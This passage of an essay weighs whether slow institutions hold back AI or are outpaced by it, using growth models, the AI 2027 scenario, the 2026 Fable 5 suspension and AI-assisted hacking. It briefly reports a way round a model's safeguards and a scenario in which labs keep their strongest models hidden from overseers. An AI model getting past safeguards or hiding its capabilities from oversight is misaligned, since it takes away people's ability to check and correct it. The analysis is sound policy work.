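The tables omit permission to build because industries don't sell it to each other. Binder expects projects refused in strict places to move to permissive ones. That seems likely for factories, which can be built almost anywhere, but less likely for power lines, which must cross the land between the places they connect. His calculation concerns tonnes of steel and numbers of machines, and he says that whether AI can replace doctors is irrelevant to it. Industrial output could therefore double every year while a drug trial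 still took eight years.

### Shrinking the slow part

AI could also learn to do the slow tasks that now hold up the rest of the work. How much this helps depends on how quickly the list of human-only tasks shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research and finds that growth slows if the list shrinks too slowly, because the remaining tasks take up a growing share of research costs. In the model, greater ability alone cannot keep progress exponential if the number of AI copies stays fixed. AI must also become cheaper to run, so that a laboratory can run more copies, which has the same effect as population growth among human researchers.

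Other models allow faster growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Davidson and colleagues in which discoveries in one field help research in others, and growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines generate data as they work, which helps other machines learn related tasks. A few fully automated industries grow faster than the rest of the economy, which automates only once data spills over to it. Growth eventually becomes explosive if investment keeps up, but automating almost every task takes a long time. None of these models can show how fast the list will shrink, because their authors have to assume the rate or infer it from machines much less capable than today's.

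Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a well-known case for optimism about biology in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asked what would still hold them back. His list, which would satisfy most critics, includes the speed of cells and animals, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these limits to constrain intelligence at first, but he thinks it will get around many of them later. For example, researchers might design experiments that answer more questions at once, or learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from animals.

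Growth models predict that more researchers will bring faster growth, but the precedent is discouraging. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that the world has already added a great many researchers, and it expects ideas to keep meeting barriers to implementation. Amodei replies that medical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug twice as effective needs about a quarter as many. He cites the Covid vaccines, which regulators authorised within a year because they worked so well.

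Amodei predicts that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. That is a tenfold speed-up, the most the bottleneck formula allows when a tenth of the work cannot be sped up. It would cut the twelve-year drug programme to about fourteen months, so trials and approval, which now take eight years, would have to fit within that time. Covid vaccine makers completed trials and approval that quickly with tens of thousands of volunteers and a disease so common that enough of them caught it within months. A treatment meant to add decades to healthy people's lives would take far longer to show its effect.

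## If institutions lag behind AI, do they slow it down or lose control of it?

Slow drug trials, courts and procurement offices are the critics' best evidence that AI will change society gradually. Many people who expect an intelligence explosion accept this evidence but find it alarming, because they think nobody will be ready for superintelligent machines if laws and organisations need decades to adjust. Since both camps agree that institutions are slow, their disagreement must come from other premises.

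### What else each argument needs

The brake argument is that AI changes the world only when people use it, and that they can't do much with it until firms, laws and professions have adjusted. This makes the transformation slow only if nearly all of AI's important effects depend on people who can refuse or delay them, and if AI doesn't become vastly more capable in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", recognize the second condition, which is partly why they argue that slow adoption also slows invention.

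According to the danger argument, some technologies affect people who never adopted them. A burglar can use new tools without the bank's approval, and if the bank takes two years to order new locks, the delay helps the burglar. For this to threaten a whole society, the tools must be powerful, and AI must keep improving inside a few companies even if most of the economy barely uses it. Institutions must also be unable to speed up when it matters, even with emergency powers or help from AI.

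Both arguments could be right about different things. Hospitals might take thirty years to reorganise around AI while criminals take thirty days.

### A fast laboratory in a slow world

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes, month by month, how AI could advance rapidly with little outside adoption. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, prioritizes AI research when developing its models, so each model speeds up work on the next. A multiplier measures the speedup. At 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

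| Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Who has OpenBrain's best model |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Customers can use Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | 3 | OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house, and a few dozen US officials know its full abilities |
| March 2027 | 4 | OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 in-house |
| June 2027 | 10 | Agent-3 is still in-house |
| September 2027 | 50 | Agent-4 is in-house, and the public has had a smaller version of Agent-3 since July |

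The scenario is full of slow institutions, but their slowness does not hold back the research. The Pentagon wants the technology but gets it late because of its procurement rules. Britain's AI Security Institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but the agreement covers only release to customers, so the institute learns nothing about models that OpenBrain keeps for itself. Rival companies ask for regulation after the White House has already taken OpenBrain's side.

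In AI 2027, bottlenecks slow AI progress. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working thirty times faster than a person, yet the pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples. By September the main limit is the supply of chips for experiments. AI 2027 also assumes that only about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power, which grows at its usual pace. Making algorithmic progress ten times faster therefore speeds up overall progress about fivefold. The two contributions add together, so faster progress in algorithms helps even if computing power grows no faster. The bottleneck formula would allow no more than a doubling, but it applies to steps that must follow one another.

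OpenBrain still needs the outside world for chips, electricity and money. In the scenario, it has $35 billion in revenue and $40 billion in computing costs in 2026, so investors have to cover a gap even before the research speeds up. If customers adopted AI much more slowly, investors might stop paying. The loop can run ahead of adoption as long as investors expect adoption to follow, so it depends on society more than it first appears.

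### How the scenario has held up

The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for these events, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%.

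The forecasters were nearly right about the technology but much less accurate about politics and public opinion, as critics of Singularity forecasts would have expected. The scenario has China's leaders merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently had not happened. The forecasters' largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, though they suspect it was a poor measure.

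The August update also shows how much the forecast depends on one poorly measured number, the speed-up AI already gives programmers at the leading companies. The simplest version of the forecast subtracts one from that speed-up and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate. It ends when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Kokotajlo puts that point at a speed-up of 20.

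| Present speed-up | Doubling time of (speed-up − 1) | Doublings needed to reach 20 | Date reached, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 3.5 months | 2.7 | Mid-2027 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's own estimate | 5 months | 4.2 | Spring 2028 |
| 1.04, the low end of an experiment | 5 months | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |

The staff probably overestimate how much help they get from AI, while the experiment probably underestimates it because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part.

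Outside forecasters have also moved towards the scenario. In 2025 the forecasting company FutureSearch built its own versions of the models and expected a slower pace because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later its team found many of the scenario's predictions "scarily close" to reality. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15% but still unlikely.

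Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. This assumption makes the forecasts clearer, but it also means they don't predict whether governments will intervene. If government intervention delays automated programmers, the delay will not disprove the forecast or the critics who expected the intervention.

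### A hundred minutes a day

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, philosophers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) consider how acceleration would affect decision-makers by imagining the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. In this scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project starts. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real crisis, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

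MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technology would accelerate while human thought and official timetables would not. If everything accelerated equally, history would end up in the same place sooner. A tenfold speed-up in technology alone would be like keeping technology at its old pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In their small example from the pandemic, American regulators held the key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the law required them to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

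MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is likely because human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total mental work AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Even if AI's effort grew only tenfold a year, a much smaller figure than theirs, it would soon dominate the total. If human and AI effort each started a year at 1 unit and human effort grew by 4%, their combined effort would rise from 2 units to about 11 by the end of the year. Discoveries would not rise in proportion, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug development and particle physics would speed up much less than mathematics or computer science.

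The picture of a nearly sleeping humanity, however, assumes that technology would keep moving without people, which is the point in dispute. People who were awake for a hundred minutes a day would also build and buy far less, so most technology would slow down too, and the Manhattan Project would have taken decades. Technology could advance while people slept only if machines did the work without needing human approval. The thought experiment therefore fits a laboratory staffed by AI researchers fairly well, but it fits a hospital poorly.

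MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that people can't leave all the hard decisions to wise machines later. Some dangers, such as new weapons, may arrive before trustworthy AI advisers do. Rival powers may agree to share control of AI only while none of them knows who will win. These are good reasons to prepare early, even if the century of progress took thirty years.

### When people act on the forecast

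Both arguments treat institutions as passive. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people also react to what they expect. His main targets are scenarios in which humanity gradually hands control to AI with little resistance. He separates the technological Singularity from a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by the expectation of superintelligence. The social singularity could come first, and it could delay or prevent the machines people feared.

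Predictions about AI might defeat themselves, because people who believe that AI will take their jobs or their freedom might organise to stop it. The mechanism resembles a bank run, except that depositors who expect a bank to fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička imagines a bloc of people whose living depends on AI facing another bloc whom it has harmed. He notes that the threatened workers are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier ones. American screenwriters have already gone on strike partly over AI.

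His historical examples don't support his argument well. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rural rioters smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, but he admits that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. He also accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the people it was aimed at. And he doesn't say how large a reaction must be to count as a social singularity, so almost any outcome would fit.

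Expectations can also speed AI up. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who are sure AI will transform the world feel pressure to build it before their rivals do. Vinge made the same point about competitive advantage in 1993. But the same expectations can lead forecasters to try to slow AI down. In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project published proposals for slowing American AI development, and on 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. If Congress acted on such advice, *AI 2027* would have helped prevent what it predicted.

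### Two models withdrawn in one evening

Governments can sometimes act quickly on AI. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it could not reliably check customers' nationality.

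*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the US directive to an Amazon researcher's report of a way round Fable's safeguards that might help hackers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic obeyed, but argued that the same standard would stop almost every new model in the industry.

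On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that, in return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity (The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Customers got the models back on 1 July, 19 days after losing them.

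So an institution can act within hours. The Commerce Department could do so partly because it already had broad powers under a 2018 law and one company could turn the models off. The department also skipped much of what makes other institutions slow. It gave no public notice, while the vaccine regulators had to give notice and hear outside advisers. Congress had never written rules for the purpose, however. Reddie observes that export controls were designed for things that cross borders and fit badly with a model that stays on American computers and answers questions from abroad.

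Ten days before the order, the president had signed another that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that licensing began anyway. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request on 26 June, and the administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for such cases but did not publish it. The Center is a liberal think tank that often opposes the administration, but its dates match the companies' accounts.

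The episode is evidence that governments can stop a commercial AI product. It is much weaker evidence that they could stop the process in *AI 2027*, because the order restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones. Barring foreign employees must have hurt the company's research, but in the scenario OpenBrain's most dangerous models are the ones it never sells. Such an order would also be useless against a model whose files anyone can download.

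### Codes and break-ins

In December, AI capabilities forced institutions to change their plans. On the 5th, Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, and on 2 December the National Security Agency urged organisations to switch to newer "post-quantum" methods, which rest on different mathematics. According to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, American and British officials had been aiming for the start of 2031. The two companies had planned to switch their own systems "several years out" and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

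Nobody has reported an attack that uses the weaknesses, and the companies and the government say there is no immediate threat to the public. Delay matters all the same, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later. A rule usually credited to the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows how much. Suppose an organisation needs m years to switch, its data must stay secret for s years, and somebody will be able to break the old code in b years. Data sent just before the switch is at risk if

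m + s > b

If medical records must stay private for ten years, switching to a new code in early 2031 is safe only if the old one survives for about 14 years. If the switch is finished in mid-2027, the old code needs to survive for only about ten and a half. Organisations can switch faster, and AI may shorten the time until the old code is broken, but nobody can shorten the time that messages already stored by a spy must stay secret.

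DT Next's *OpenAI, Anthropic to push forward post-quantum migration to first half of 2027* reports that the companies are withholding their methods and the dates of their discoveries. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from working out how long the government took to respond. The companies that have promised to move fastest also understand the problem best. A small hospital has to wait for its suppliers to update their software and equipment.

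Ordinary cyberattacks rose in the same months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks" (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. Nippon.com's "Double Trouble" (November 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, a more than sevenfold rise in the daily rate. Investigators suspect AI in many of these cases but have not confirmed it in all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October, according to Newsweek's "FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...".

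The British agency added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but used no new methods, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. Defenders therefore had the remedy but had not applied it. Suppose attackers need 20 days to turn a newly published software flaw into a working attack, and a hospital needs 30 days to test and install the fix. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days. Cutting it to an hour adds less than another day, so any further change in the exposure depends mostly on how quickly the hospital tests and installs the fix.

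### Laws on a calendar

Legislatures have moved faster on AI than on industrial accidents, which American states took about forty years to address. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the largest AI developers. The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026) describes the California and New York laws, and Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) describes the Illinois law.

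| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Undergo annual independent audits |

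*AI 2027* cites a finding by the research organisation METR that the length of programming tasks AI could finish had doubled about every four months since 2024. If that pace held, their length would grow eightfold in the year between the signing of New York's law and its start, and about nineteenfold in the seventeen months before Illinois's first audits. A rule that named particular abilities would be out of date before it took effect. But these laws mostly require companies to disclose what they know, and a 72-hour deadline works as well for future models as for present ones.

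The laws also cover part of the problem that the June order missed. California requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, the information that London lacks in *AI 2027*. But the penalties are small. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

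Regulators could also use AI to keep up. Evans and colleagues argue that governments will need their own AI systems to check the ones that companies and other branches of government use. Otherwise, they write, financial regulators will be sending graduates with spreadsheets to catch AI-assisted traders. But adopting these systems is itself slow, because a regulator has to buy, test and learn to trust one before it can catch anyone.

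### Where each argument holds

The important difference between areas is whether anyone has to agree before AI takes effect, and sorting them by industry hides it. Permission, trust and physical work all slow adoption, but only permission and trust give society a chance to refuse.

| Area | What must happen first | Which argument fits better |
|---|---|---|
| New medicines | Trials, regulators' permission, patients' trust | Brake |
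| Courts and schools | Changes in law, public trust | Brake |
| Robots and power plants | Construction, usually with permission | Brake, weaker where governments want the growth |
| Office work | Employers' trust | Brake, weaker where rivals force the pace |
| Release of a new commercial model | Since June 2026, in practice, the US government's consent | Brake, in the United States |
| AI research inside a laboratory | Chips, electricity, investors' money | Danger, limited by the supply of chips |
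| Biological weapons | Laboratory work and materials, but nobody's agreement | Danger, slowed by the physical work |
| Hacking and code-breaking | Almost nothing | Danger |

Governments can move an area up or down this list. The June order required permission where none had been needed, and it worked because a few companies control the most advanced models. Attackers who used cheap open models in the autumn didn't need anyone's permission.

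The brake argument would be much weaker if a laboratory showed that it was making a year's progress on algorithms every month or two while use of AI elsewhere stayed roughly as it is now. It would also be weaker if AI-assisted attackers shut down a country's power or payments for weeks, because AI would then have had a large effect on the victims without their adopting it. Slow change in medicine would not favor the brake argument over the danger argument, since both predict it.

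The danger argument would weaken if the speed-up that AI gives programmers stopped growing for a year or more while models kept improving on tests. That would suggest that the laboratories have bottlenecks that better software does not remove. The argument could also weaken if attempted break-ins kept rising while successful ones fell. Jedlička's argument needs evidence of reactions strong enough to change what companies build. Voters' rejection of data centres in November 2026 is some evidence for it, but the flat survey in the AI Futures Project's review is evidence against it.

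If the old cryptography fails after most organisations have switched, the public may see nothing happen, and critics could take that as proof that capability never set the pace. Similarly, programmers spent years repairing computers before the year 2000, very little broke, and many people concluded that the problem had been exaggerated. Comparing the dates when banks, hospitals and governments finished the switch with the date when someone first broke the old codes in practice will give better evidence.
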